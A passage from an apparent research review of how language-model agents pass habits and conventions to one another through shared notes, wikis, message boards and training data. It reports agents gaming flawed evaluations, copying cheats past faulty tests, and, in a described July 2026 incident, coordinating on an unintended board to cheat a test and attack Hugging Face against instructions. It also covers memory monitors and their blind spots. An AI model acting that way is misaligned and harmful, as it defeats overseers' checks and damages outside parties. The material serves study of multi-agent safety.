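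Developers could also repeat their safety tests after release, and the frozen copies that Al-Tawaha and colleagues used are a good way to do it. This takes staff who may already be busy with the next model, and the tests would have to be frequent. If developers had tested the customer service agent only every 50 rounds, it would have passed at round 50 and kept its new habit until round 100.

Another remedy is to have a second copy of the model check the agent's actions without reading the shared memory, so that the notes cannot persuade it. Redwood Research thinks that this, together with repeated tests and asking the model itself to look for suspicious memories, could remove much of the risk with little loss of performance. However, a model that has come to agree with a note may not report it, and a reviewer without the memory lacks context. For example, it might not realise that a detail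 in a letter to one patient came from another patient's file.

For that kind of mistake, Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that does check the memory. Before the agent replies, the monitor compares the people and subjects in the request with those in the retrieved notes. It caught 97 to 98 percent of violations on requests it had not seen before, though this figure doesn't account for false alarms. Such a monitor would probably miss a resentful note about a manager, because the note contains nobody's private details. The reviewer without memory wouldn't see the note either, but it could still detect if the agent started to neglect its work.

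## Conventions that agents made up among themselves

By playing a game, an agent can discover that a rule it inherited is wrong, but it can't test a name this way because any name works as long as everyone uses it. Names are therefore a good test of prediction 3. If no option is better than the others, groups that start out alike should settle on different ones by chance.

### The naming game

In the naming game, players meet in pairs and try to call something by the same name, with no leader and no view of the whole group. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, 2006) simulates this game with very simple players. Each player keeps a list of names. At each meeting, one player says a name from its list. If the listener knows that name, both players delete all their others, and if not, the listener adds it. At first most meetings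 fail and the lists grow. Once a few names are common enough for meetings to succeed, the lists shrink quickly until one name is left.

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language-model agents play a version of this game. Each group had 24 agents built on the same model. A program repeatedly paired two of them at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt showed an agent its last five meetings and listed the letters in a new random order each time, but it did not mention that the agent was part of a group.

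Groups of agents built on each of the four models agreed on a letter, and with three of the models they did so within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, as did groups that could use all 26 letters.

Different groups settled on different letters, which matches prediction 3. Agents within a group came to agree because they earned points for matching, not because of chance drift. A letter that got ahead tended to stay ahead, whereas under random copying its popularity would have wandered up and down. Chance mattered mainly at the start, when no letter had a lead.

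Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, examined how agents choose. They ran 432 naming games with groups of 16 agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, in which each agent could meet only three neighbours. The agents' choices fitted a rule called fictitious play, in which a player expects partners to go on choosing as they recently have. If a share b of recent partners chose a letter, then choosing it should earn an average of

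100b − 50(1 − b) = 150b − 50

The best choice is always the letter that recent partners chose most often, even if only three in ten of them chose it. Following this rule is the strongest form of conformist bias, applied to a very small sample.

Which agents could meet also mattered. Tightly clustered networks kept more competing letters than well-mixed networks, in which any agent was a few steps from any other. A longer memory slowed agreement in the well-mixed networks, but it made the clustered ones settle sooner, with several letters still in use. According to Baronchelli (2026), Centola and Baronchelli had found something similar with people in 2015. One name took over when anyone could meet anyone, but local names could last in more restricted networks.

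### A preference that appears only with experience

In Ashery and colleagues' groups, some of the ten letters won much more often than others, whereas by chance each would win about a tenth of the time. The letters that won most often differed between models.

Individual preferences explain part of this. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, most began with A, and their groups always settled on A. When A was not among the ten letters, agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no detectable preference in their first choices, but their groups still favoured particular letters.

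To find out why, the researchers reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. Agents built on Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8 percent of their first meetings, too close to half to count as a preference. In their second meeting, they nearly always kept their letter if it had matched and switched if it had not. M's share was 48.7 percent in that meeting and rose to 56.3 percent in the third.

The difference came mostly from agents with mixed experience. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M went back to M 85 percent of the time, while an agent with the opposite history went back to Q only 45 percent of the time.

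Ashery and colleagues conclude that a group can have a bias that its members lack. Individual agents showed no bias when their memories were empty, but they did treat the letters differently once they had certain histories. A developer could look for this bias by giving single agents invented histories, without running a whole group. It is hard to choose which histories to try, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with the number of letters and the length of the memory.

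### Large groups leave less to chance

Luck averages out in a large group, so even a slight preference can decide the outcome. A standard formula from population genetics shows how quickly this happens. Suppose two names start out equally common, and learners copy one of them 1 + s times as readily as the other. In a group of N, the probability that the favoured name takes over is about

1/(1 + e^(−Ns))

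When s is 0.02, the favoured name wins 62 percent of the time in a group of 24, 88 percent in a group of 100 and 98 percent in a group of 200. The naming game differs in detail, but the same reasoning applies.

In a later study, *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), Ashery, Baronchelli and others varied the size of the group. They report that interaction could strengthen a preference that individual agents had, create one where they had none, or reverse it. To study very large groups, the researchers measured how often each model chose each word after a given history, then ran simulated agents that chose words with those probabilities. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. That threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the pair of words.

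Prediction 3 therefore needs a limit. Small, separate groups should develop different conventions, but large groups with the same weights should all settle on the same one (prediction 4). *In Search of Machine Normativity* argues that this kind of regularity is not really a norm, because a norm could have been different.

This also makes small tests less useful. In the example above, someone who ran 40 groups of 24 agents would expect the favoured name to win in about 25 of them. If the two names were equally good, that name would still win in at least 25 groups about 8 percent of the time, so the tester might well dismiss the result as luck. But a deployment with thousands of agents would pick the favoured name almost every time.

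Large groups may also fail to agree at all. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment by De Marzo and others in which agents had no memory and earned nothing for matching. Each agent in turn saw what all the others had chosen, then chose again between two options. Most models leaned towards the majority, but beyond a certain group size agreement became extremely unlikely. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested. More capable models could generally agree in larger groups, and all of these models are now old, so current ones may have much higher limits.

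### Overturning a convention

Once a group had agreed on a letter, it kept using that letter. Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter and measured how many it took to convert everyone else. In a similar experiment with people, it took about 25 percent of the group.

Among agents, the share of a group needed to change its convention ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. The low figure came from Llama 3 groups of 48, where 2 percent is a single agent. Those agents could remember only three meetings instead of five, which may have made them easier to convert. Llama 3.1 groups that began with everyone using the letter Q, the weaker of the two for that model, switched to M without any pressure.

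So a convention's survival depends on the model's weights as well as on how many agents follow it. If a group has settled by chance on a name that its model is slightly biased against, one agent that keeps using another name might be enough to change it. Even a majority of newcomers may fail to replace a name that the model is biased towards.

### Names that nobody asked for

Agents in a naming game have to choose a name, and they earn points when their choices match. In *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies*, Price, Baronchelli and colleagues (2026) looked for names that agents coined without such a game. They tracked names through 2,557,395 messages by 44,845 agents or accounts in eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and a public social network.

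Agents everywhere coined many names, but few became shared. Chance could explain this even if the agents never judged the names, because a rare name seldom takes over under random copying. Agents were also more likely to adopt names they had been exposed to, as random copying predicts. Adoption was highest near the agent that coined the name.

Shorter names spread more in the towns and on the social network, which looks like content bias. But people tend to have short words for things they mention often, and agents may do the same. If so, the short names may have spread because their subjects kept coming up.

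Names that spread across a town within hours mostly referred to tools and proposals. When agents in one town tried to write outside their simulation, they coined a burst of new names. Agents seem to coin names when they have something new to do together.

The follow-up experiments support prediction 3 most directly. Agents had to refer to objects with no distinguishing features, so nothing about the objects could have suggested one label over another. The agents introduced labels, and independent populations settled on different ones.

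*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counted how many phrases of one to five words agents on Moltbook started and stopped using each day. The rate of new phrases fell after an early burst but levelled off well above zero, and old phrases kept disappearing. This turnover is compatible with the naming experiments, because new topics bring new phrases even when a community's names for old things are stable.

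### Phrases in simulated towns

Emergence World, a project of the New York company Emergence, placed agents in eight small simulated societies for days or weeks. The agents held roles, earned and spent a currency, voted, and could amend a constitution. Nobody told them to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. Baronchelli reports that in one society "cold hands" became a term for independent reviewers. Agents in another warned each other that "the ledger remembers", meaning their conduct was on record and could harm them later. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), a commentary on the Guardian's report of the project, agents used that phrase more than five thousand times.

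Each world ran only once, so, as Baronchelli points out, the results show that such expressions can arise but not how reliably they do. Prediction 3 also remains untested, because different phrases in different worlds could reflect chance, different events or different models. Running each world several times from the same start would help distinguish these explanations. Price and colleagues' eight towns may well be these same eight societies, in which case the two reports are not independent evidence.

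An agent built on GPT-5.1 wrote a similar phrase in *TerraLingua*, the simulated world whose designers invoke dual inheritance theory: "The grid forgets; artifacts remember." The agent that warned others about the ledger used a Mistral model in an unrelated simulation, so neither could have copied the other. The resemblance probably comes from what the models learned in training. But researchers picked these two phrases out of a great many messages, so they are only anecdotal evidence.

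In *TerraLingua*, unlike in most naming games, agents die and newcomers inherit their texts. The world starts with only food and agents. The paper notes that culture accumulates only if newcomers copy accurately, useful changes survive, and later agents improve on them. It reports branching families of texts, in which new texts build on old ones, as well as cooperative norms, division of labour and attempts at government.

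*TerraLingua* traces the differences between its runs to particular innovations and ways of organising. That fits prediction 3, in which an early accident sends otherwise similar groups in different directions. However, a language model did much of the interpreting, and a family tree of texts shows which came from which but not why agents kept some and ignored others. A neutral version of the world would give each agent randomly chosen texts to read.

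### A wiki where every writer was new

The best evidence about chance drift outside a laboratory comes from the public wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board in May and June 2026. Its full public record shows what each agent could see before it wrote. De Marzo and colleagues studied the 1,201 usernames that wrote on pages about the agents' test questions. A typical username was active for about two hours, and the agent behind it remembered nothing afterwards, but the pages usually stayed up for about two weeks. Later agents could therefore learn from earlier ones only by reading, as in the memory-file experiments, although nobody had designed the wiki for this purpose.

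Agents built their wiki usernames from pieces such as "Helper", "Research" and "Scout". They copied each piece roughly in proportion to how often they saw it, so if two in ten recent names contained "Scout", about two in ten newcomers used it. About two of the five most popular pieces dropped out of the top five each day.

A model of chance drift reproduces this well. In the model, each newcomer builds a name from three pieces, copying each at random from the last 30 names, except that 7 percent of pieces are new. The model produces 252 different pieces, compared with the agents' 256, and uses the most popular piece 477 times, compared with their 432. These two matches are not strong evidence, because De Marzo and colleagues chose the 7 percent to fit them. The model also gets the popularity of the other pieces about right, which is stronger evidence.

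They also compared 17 pairs of competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a test. Let ρ (rho) be the share of form A among the examples an agent sees. The agent writes A with probability

μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ

where μ_A is the probability of writing A when every example has B, and μ_B is the reverse. With m for the sum of μ_A and μ_B, the average share once new writers have replaced all the visible examples is

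ρ′ = ρ + m(μ_A/m − ρ)

This has the same form as Newson and colleagues' model of family size. Each time the examples are replaced, the share moves a fraction m of the way towards μ_A/m, the mix that agents' own habits would produce.

| Kind of form | Example | Average m | Replacements to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names coined on the wiki | R4 or #4 | 0.09 | 7.3 |
| Near-synonyms | deadline or horizon | 0.23 | 2.7 |
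| Typing habits | 1,234 or 1234 | 0.28 | 2.1 |

The last column follows from the values of m. The weights pull typing habits back towards the model's own style within a few replacements. They affect names that agents coined much less, so a name that gets ahead by chance can stay ahead much longer.

Forms tended to be consistent within a page but differed between pages. When the form on an agent's page differed from the one in recent edits elsewhere, the agent followed the page 72 percent of the time. This matches prediction 3, with pages in place of groups. Shared tasks could explain some of the pattern, because agents on the same page often had the same task. For instance, a task that involved large numbers from one website might have led them all to type numbers as that website did.

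De Marzo and colleagues worry most that such a population is easy to steer. Every agent was new, so none remembered an older convention, and the first to write on a page could set the form for later agents. The risk is greatest for new content, because the agents' weights do little to bias them against it.

### A message board among isolated agents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some noticed traces of others in a software store they all used and began leaving messages there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research found in the records. The agents worked together to cheat the evaluation, which led to an attack on an outside company, Hugging Face.

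An agent started the main board on the evening of 8 July, about five hours after agents had set up a different board that got far less use. The agent called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, and began by asking for help. The task was impossible, though its designers had not intended that. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

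PHASEONE10841 may have had the idea independently, since agents with the same weights, tools and problem are likely to think of similar solutions. *More than Independent* (2026) calls this effect salience and distinguishes it from precedent, which is following what others have already posted. In its experiments, salience measured between two copies of a model predicted how often groups of up to 16 copies would share answers on a wiki. Precedent also contributed, because agents that held an answer posted it more often after reading other agents' posts.

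Salience can explain why agents started two boards within hours, but not why one grew so much larger. A board is useful only if other agents read it, so agents benefit from choosing the one others have chosen, as in the naming game. A small early lead could therefore have grown into a large one. The main board may also have been easier to find or more helpful, and we can't tell from a single incident which of these mattered.

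### HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP

The agents soon developed ways of working together. They named themselves, often after their tasks, and put the sender's and recipient's names in the title of a message, along with a label to use in the reply. Agents with the same task called each other "exact duplicates" and formed teams.

They also adopted the words HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP to manage shared tools and avoid interfering with one another's work. Baronchelli writes that these terms came to have practical effect, and that some agents began signing messages cryptographically after others impersonated them. The rules did not always work, and the agents sometimes came into conflict.

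Chance probably had little to do with the choice of these words. "Stop" was used in its ordinary sense, and programmers commonly speak of the owner of a piece of code. Another group of agents with the same weights would quite likely choose the same terms, but it would be surprising if that group also came up with "cold hands". These words are therefore better evidence of conventions passing between agents than of groups drifting apart.

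About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as its founder. It chose a name similar to the founder's, with a different ending so that others could tell them apart. The founder gave it a file of its work so far, and it became the founder's designated successor. It then organised much of the board's work, sending about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that traced back to it, often through other agents that had passed on parts of their assignments.

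OpenAI launched more sets of agents on 10 and 11 July. The new agents started from the weights alone, found a board that already had rules, tools and coordinators, and quickly adopted its practices. Some learned from messages written before they started, which is oblique transmission, but many older agents were still running and could instruct them directly. The incident therefore doesn't show whether the written record alone would have been enough to pass on the practices.

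It might not have been, judging by how the episode ended. By the morning of 12 July many runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators identified, and work on the attack dropped sharply. But the agents had also found little that helped with their tests, so they may have had less reason to continue. METR also warns that some of its figures are approximate, because it relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable to analyse the records.

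### How much the conventions contributed

Baronchelli argues that the conventions helped agents organise the attack once it was under way, but did not cause it. The order of events supports him. Many agents had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat before they found one another. A word like HOLD gives an agent no reason to attack anyone, and it could just as easily help a group pause a bad plan.

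But an impossible test gave each agent a reason to cheat on it, not to attack another company. The plan to attack came from a few agents and spread through the board. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing soon joined it. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their tasks, but they thought it would help the group and were inclined to help their peers. The plan was itself a cultural trait, and it led agents away from their instructions, although nobody outside OpenAI can say how their training would have scored such conduct.

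The agents using the board also achieved things together that the investigators think even long-running agents of similar ability could not have managed alone. Shared names, addresses and rules for dividing work presumably made some of that possible. These conventions may have affected how many agents pursued the aim and how far they got, though they did not supply the aim itself.

The incident can't provide the comparison needed to measure that contribution, but a closed simulation could. Some groups would have a board with established rules, some an empty board, and some no board. If harmful plans spread as readily on the empty board as on the established one, the channel would matter more than the conventions. Some models would probably use a board without established rules, since Eichhorn and colleagues found that agents built on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra posted on a board that nobody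 had told them to use.

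## When the notes become training data

In the cases so far, agents' texts changed what later agents read, while the weights stayed the same. Prediction 5 concerns culture that also changes the slower channel, in this case the weights. The standard human example is dairy farming, which favored genes for digesting milk in adulthood.

The first farmers in Europe used milk, but few if any of them could digest its sugar, lactose, as adults. *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (2022) combines ancient DNA with 6,899 samples of animal fat from old pottery. Farmers in north-western Anatolia were dairying by the seventh millennium BC, and milk use was widespread in Europe from the Neolithic onwards. The gene variant that lets many European adults digest lactose first appears in someone who lived around 4700 to 4600 BC and became reasonably common only by about 2000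 BC, thousands of years after dairying began.

Genetic change is slow even under strong selection. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* estimates the variant's advantage at about 2 percent a generation. At that rate, a variant takes about 230 generations, or more than 6,000 years, to rise from a frequency of 1 percent to 50 percent.

Using more milk did not make the variant spread faster. Famine and disease explain its rise better, perhaps because the diarrhoea that lactose can cause is a nuisance to a healthy adult but may kill a starving one. The variant never became common in Armenia, where its frequency is still only about 6 to 8 percent, even though Antonosyan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues (2026), in *Palaeoproteomic and genetic insights into millennial-scale dairy consumption in Armenia*, found milk proteins on teeth from the second millennium BC onwards.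 They suggest that Armenians fermented their milk into products such as yoghurt, which contain less lactose. Fermentation may therefore have removed the need for a genetic change that dairying can otherwise bring about.

### From agents' text to weights

Dairying changed human genes by affecting who survived, and the knowledge of how to make cheese never entered DNA. But developers can train a model directly on what agents wrote, so the content of a note can enter the weights overnight.

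Developers can train a model on agents' text through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected examples, in this case from transcripts of agents' work. Another method is distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the output of a "teacher" model. Agents' text can also enter training data without anyone planning it. OpenAI's agents wrote on a public wiki, and a developer who gathers text from the web could collect those pages for a later model.

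Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, tested fine-tuning as an alternative to notes. They had a model extract facts from long programming conversations and write roughly 20 short practice dialogues for each fact, then trained a small model on the dialogues. The small model answered 80.4 percent of questions about the original conversation from its weights alone. When it relied on a summary that had been compressed three times as new work came in, it answered 36.8 percent.

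Some of that gap probably comes from the source text rather than the weights. The practice dialogues were based on the full transcripts, whereas each summary was based on the summary before it, and Liu's text games showed how much that kind of rewriting loses. Dennis and colleagues also trained each model on everything at once, so their result doesn't show what would survive repeated rounds of training. They note that the great majority of commercial assistants don't update their weights for individual users.

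### Skills lost in copying

A group can lose a skill through repeated copying, even if everyone tries to learn from the best. Henrich (2004) developed a model of this in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* to explain the loss of skills in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At one Tasmanian site, people left one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 about 4,000 years ago, and none after that.

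In Henrich's model, N learners all copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short by an amount α (alpha). But copies vary, and now and then a learner does better than the person they copied. If w measures how widely copies vary, average skill changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + w(0.577 + ln N)

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. More learners make an unusually good copy more likely. Suppose a skill is hard to learn, with α seven times as large as w. It will improve among 1,000 learners and decline among 400, and the break-even point is about 620. For an easier skill, with α only five times w, 84 learners are enough. A shrinking population can therefore lose its hardest skills while its simple ones go on improving. Henrich argues that this fits Tasmania, where stone tools became somewhat finer as bone tools disappeared.

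The Tasmanian case is disputed. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review that found no overall loss of complexity, since Tasmanians still made canoes, clothes and complex stone tools. In its own experiment, paper plane designs improved over the generations when people could learn from one earlier maker, but not when they could learn from two or four. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* lists findings on both sides of the wider debate about population size. The claim that larger populations lose fewer skills is more controversial than the claim that copying can lose skills.

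### Models trained on earlier models' text

Le applies these ideas to lineages of language models, in which each model trains partly on text from the previous model and partly on fresh text by people. The theory follows single items of knowledge, such as a rare word or a fact, and has three parameters:

- φ (phi) is the probability that the fresh text supplies the item.
- σ (sigma) is the probability that the model-written text passes it on, if the previous model had it.
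- u is the probability that the item has stopped being true since the previous generation.

The share of items that the lineage holds correctly then settles at

q* = φ/(1 − (1 − φ)σ(1 − u))

With φ at 0.2 and σ at 0.9, the lineage holds 71 percent of the items up to date if nothing changes (u = 0) and 57 percent if a tenth of the facts change each generation (u = 0.1). The difference is facts it still holds in an outdated version. Without fresh text, φ is zero and the lineage eventually loses everything, unless copying is perfect and the world never changes.

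Liu's handover notes fit the same equation, with φ at 0.14, σ at about 0.87 and u at zero.

To test the theory, Le first used trigram models, which choose each word from counts of short word sequences. One lineage started from *On the Origin of Species* and another from *Moby-Dick*, and each generation trained on 30,000 words and punctuation marks. After 12 generations of training only on their own samples, the lineages kept 20 and 18 percent of their rare words. Any amount of fresh text halted the loss. The lineages kept about half of their rare words with 10 percent fresh text and about three quarters with 30 percent. Lineages that trained on all earlier text as well as the latest samples lost none.

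Chance drift explains these losses almost completely. A word that occurs once in 30,000 words has about a 37 percent chance of being absent from the next sample of that size, and after that it can't return unless fresh text containing it is added. Le predicted the losses from random sampling alone, without fitting anything to the results, and was never off by more than three percentage points. Le describes the loss as Henrich's kind because copying fails while the world stays the same. But the resemblance is only partial, because Henrich's learners seek out the best example and these models sample whatever is there.

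Filtering the text can make the loss worse. In a lineage of OPT-125m, a small neural language model, Le kept only the half of each generation's samples to which the model assigned the highest probability. The lineage ended with 5 percent of its rare words, compared with 57 percent when Le kept a random half. The random half is a neutral condition, and the comparison shows that a preference for typical text acts like conformist bias. A developer who removed odd-looking notes before training a model on the rest might lose rare but useful lessons in the same way.

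Fresh text also depends on someone finding things out. In a further mathematical model by Le, people either investigate a question or ask the current AI model, and what they write trains the next one. People switch from investigating to asking until asking is no better than investigating, which is Rogers' paradox again. If investigating uses up 30 percent of the value of a right answer, the AI ends up right 70 percent of the time. People do better if they can check its answers with little effort and investigate only the wrong ones. Le has not tested this part with real users.

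### Where a lineage keeps what it knows

Every generation in the OPT-125m experiments started from the original weights, which came from training on a large body of human text. When Le trained the models only on their own output, without a filter, they still had 59 percent of their rare words after ten generations, compared with the 33 percent that chance drift alone would have left. This is probably because the original weights supplied words that the copied text had lost.

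To see what happens when models pass on their weights as well as their text, Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities. Some of them moved to a different city between generations. One set of lineages restarted from the original weights each generation, and another continued from the previous generation's weights. The table gives the results with 30 percent fresh text.

| Facts that change per generation | Restarted: correct | Restarted: outdated | Inherited: correct | Inherited: outdated |
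|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| 10% | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% |

Inheriting weights helped most when nothing changed, because training added new facts to those the weights already stored. When people moved, the inherited weights also retained old addresses. The inheriting lineages still gave more correct answers than the restarted ones at every rate of change. But when 40 percent of people moved each generation, a lineage given only fresh text did much better than either, with 53 percent of its answers correct.

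Lineages that inherited their weights preserved general vocabulary less well than those restarted from the original weights. On summaries of research papers written after OPT-125m's original training, restarted lineages typically gave rare words about 62 percent of the probability that an all-fresh lineage gave them. Lineages that inherited their weights gave them 44 percent and were still getting worse. Restarting helped preserve vocabulary because the original weights contained a large vocabulary that repeated training eroded. It could not restore the invented addresses because the original weights never contained them.

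These experiments all tested simple knowledge in small models. An outdated address is easy to recognise as an error, but people can disagree about whether a change in values is an error. The experiments therefore don't show whether values would fade like rare words or persist like old addresses.

### Training on answers the group accepted

In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, Zhuang (2025) trained four small language models on answers they had selected as a group. The ratchet effect is the tendency of human culture to keep improvements instead of losing them. The models solved problems separately, and an answer was kept only if the other three models all judged it correct. The models then ranked the remaining answers by qualities such as clarity and put the best in a shared memory. Once 1,024 answers had accumulated, the models were trained on them.

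Average scores on four tests, mostly of mathematics, rose by 8.8 to 18.9 points, depending on the model. Zhuang removed the steps one at a time to find out which ones mattered.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Models before the experiment | 41.5 |
| Full system | 54.8 |
| Without training into weights | 45.5 |
| Without the shared memory | 49.6 |
| Without checking by peers | 37.8 |

The 41.5 is the average of the four models' starting scores. Without the peer check, the models ended up below that average, so training on unchecked answers seems to have been worse than no training. With the check, training led to much larger gains than shared memory alone.

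Peer checking works well for mathematics because the answers are definite, and models that make different mistakes can catch one another's. Mixed groups also improved faster than groups of similar models. However, Zhuang warns that training on shared answers can make the models more alike, which would gradually weaken the check. Agreement among agents may be little evidence that a working habit is good. In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a cheat they had seen accepted, so a vote among them might well have approved it.

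### Correcting a habit or fixing it in place

Training on agents' text can correct a bad habit if the examples show better behaviour. Dennis and colleagues did this on a small scale, using practice dialogues that showed only the right approach when an agent had made an error and later repaired it. The trained model correctly answered 74.6 percent of questions about such corrections, compared with 36.3 percent for the model with the summary.

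The same procedure will reinforce a habit if the rule for choosing examples favours it. In Vaid's programming tasks, the automatic label accepted cheats and rejected correct code. A developer who fine-tuned a model on only the accepted submissions would have trained it entirely on cheats. A developer would face a similar problem when selecting the best-rated conversations from the customer service agent that learned to give unreasonable refunds.

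Training a habit into a model also changes what counts as divergence. Suppose agents learn from one another's notes to skip slow tests, and a developer then trains the next model on their transcripts. That training rewards skipping the tests, so the behaviour no longer departs from the training objective, but it still goes against the instructions and what the developer wanted.

Deleting the notes would no longer remove the habit either. In the earlier example of a disposition that started in 0.1 percent of runs, wiping the memory every ten generations kept it below 3 percent. If training on the notes raised the starting share to 5 percent, the disposition would reach more than half of runs within nine generations, so wiping every ten generations would no longer contain it. Restarting from the original weights would help if the developer still had them and was willing to lose any useful lessons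 in the new weights.

In *ENGRAM*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a more careful way to move notes into weights. They trained a model on 600 records of answering questions, grouped into five skills. They withdrew a skill's records only if the trained model without them did about as well as the original model with them and got more than half of the test questions right. Three skills passed, and withdrawing most of their records lowered the score on new questions by 0.2 points, which could be chance. Withdrawing nearly all the records straight after training lowered it by 4.3 points.

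This check prevents a model from losing notes it still needs, but it doesn't distinguish good lessons from bad ones. A cheat that the model has learned well could pass the check, and the note explaining where the cheat came from would then go into an archive that agents no longer read. Yang and colleagues warn that training on experience can preserve errors and biases, and that their check doesn't establish safety.

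Reading the text before training may not be enough to keep bad habits out. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a procedure in which a teacher model, told that it loves owls, writes sequences of numbers. The experimenters remove any that refer to owls and train a student model on the rest. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that students can acquire a teacher's traits from such unrelated text, but not if the student and teacher started from different models. The effect is therefore a greater concern for a developer fine-tuning another copy of the same model than for one training a new model from scratch.

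The effect can extend to behavior. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), researchers gave a teacher agent an unsafe preference and had it carry out safe tasks that did not call for the unsafe action. They filtered the records of those tasks by keyword and trained a student on them, and the student still took on the preference. This is the closest evidence on whether values can pass into weights along with useful work. But the researchers created the preference deliberately, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* notes that researchers still need to investigate whether such traits persist through several rounds of distillation.

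## Where the comparison of weights with genes holds and where it fails

The table compares the main cases by how a trait passed on, what moved it, and whether it went against any standard.

| Case | Learned from | What passed on | What moved it | Outlasted those who began it? | Diverged from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human birth rates | Parents, other elders, peers | Family size, or ambitions that reduce it | Disputed: biased copying or changed circumstances | Yes | Genetic fitness |
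| Eichhorn and colleagues' message board | Peers | Data | Relevance to the reader's task | No | Nothing |
| Jha and colleagues' skill files | Peers | Working methods | Copying, with chance and selection not separated | Not tested | Nothing |
| Market that charged for tokens | One parent | System prompts | Selection, against a probable copying bias | Yes | The users' task |
| Planted ideas | Carriers, then files | Ideas that ask for repetition | Rewording, possibly selection | Yes, for up to 20 hops | Instructions, in some runs |
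| Vaid's cheats | Peers | A way past a faulty test | Payoff bias, plus independent invention | Hardly, through notes | Instructions |
| Notes after overwork | One predecessor | Attitudes | Working conditions | For one handover | No clear standard |
| Lessons from coding work | The agent's earlier runs | Strategies for fixing software | Unclear: the notes' content or mere length | While the notes were loaded | Probably the training objective |
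| Naming games | Peers | Arbitrary names | Early chance, conformity, bias in the weights | Not tested | Nothing |
| De Marzo and colleagues' wiki | Earlier agents | Usernames and wordings | Chance drift, with a pull from the weights | Yes | Nothing, for the wordings |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Peers and earlier agents | Working rules and a plan | Copying, with no comparison group | Partly | Instructions |
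| Le's lineages | The previous model | Words and facts | Chance drift, conformist filtering | Yes | Accuracy |

Only the market study has both a lasting departure from the task and a neutral condition, and its agents never chose to copy anything. The best candidate for a departure from the training objective is the effect of the lessons from coding work. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this model refused nearly all of them until it had the lessons.

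Small families spread even though selection worked against them, and this is the feature of the fall in birth rates that matters most to the theory. None of the agent cases shares it. In the market, selection favoured guessing, and in Vaid's experiments nothing removed the cheats from the record.

### How the predictions fared

Prediction 1, that traits that lower fitness can become more common if they spread between non-relatives, is therefore untested in language-model agents. Marriott and Chebib's much simpler programs behaved as predicted, and human birth rates are compatible with the prediction. Vaid's agents copied cheats readily from a shared record but hardly at all from one predecessor's notes. This also fits the prediction, but the record contained working code and the notes did not, which could explain the difference instead.

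The evidence is mixed on prediction 2, that individuals copy more when learning alone is hard. Some models used the message board more when their own data were scarce, while others did so only up to a point. Frequent copying can work, and Le cites a tournament of computer strategies in which the successful ones copied most of the time but copied well. But copying did not reliably improve the performance of Jha and colleagues' agents.

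Prediction 3 has the best support. Separate groups settled on different names, a model of random copying reproduced the usernames on the wiki, and chance explained how many rare words Le's lineages lost. The prediction applies mainly to small groups and to traits that the weights make only slightly more likely.

Good evidence also supports prediction 4, that biased copying moves traits towards what learners readily accept. Retold texts converged from different starting points, and typing habits on the wiki returned to the model's own style. But this prediction is easy to satisfy after the fact, because almost any common end point can be called an attractor. A better test is to measure a model's preferences first and then predict where a group will end up, as *In Search of Machine Normativity* did with simulated agents.

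Prediction 5, that culture changes the slower channel, comes true whenever a developer trains a model on agents' text, though the text changes the weights more directly than culture changes genes in the theory.

### Identical agents

If some people resist harmful habits better than others, and the difference is partly genetic, selection can make resistance more common. Agents built on one model have the same weights, so selection within their deployment has no such variation to act on. Lo and Zhao (2026) prove in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* that adaptation by natural selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best-adapted individuals start out rare. If no such individuals exist, natural selection alone can't produce the adaptation.

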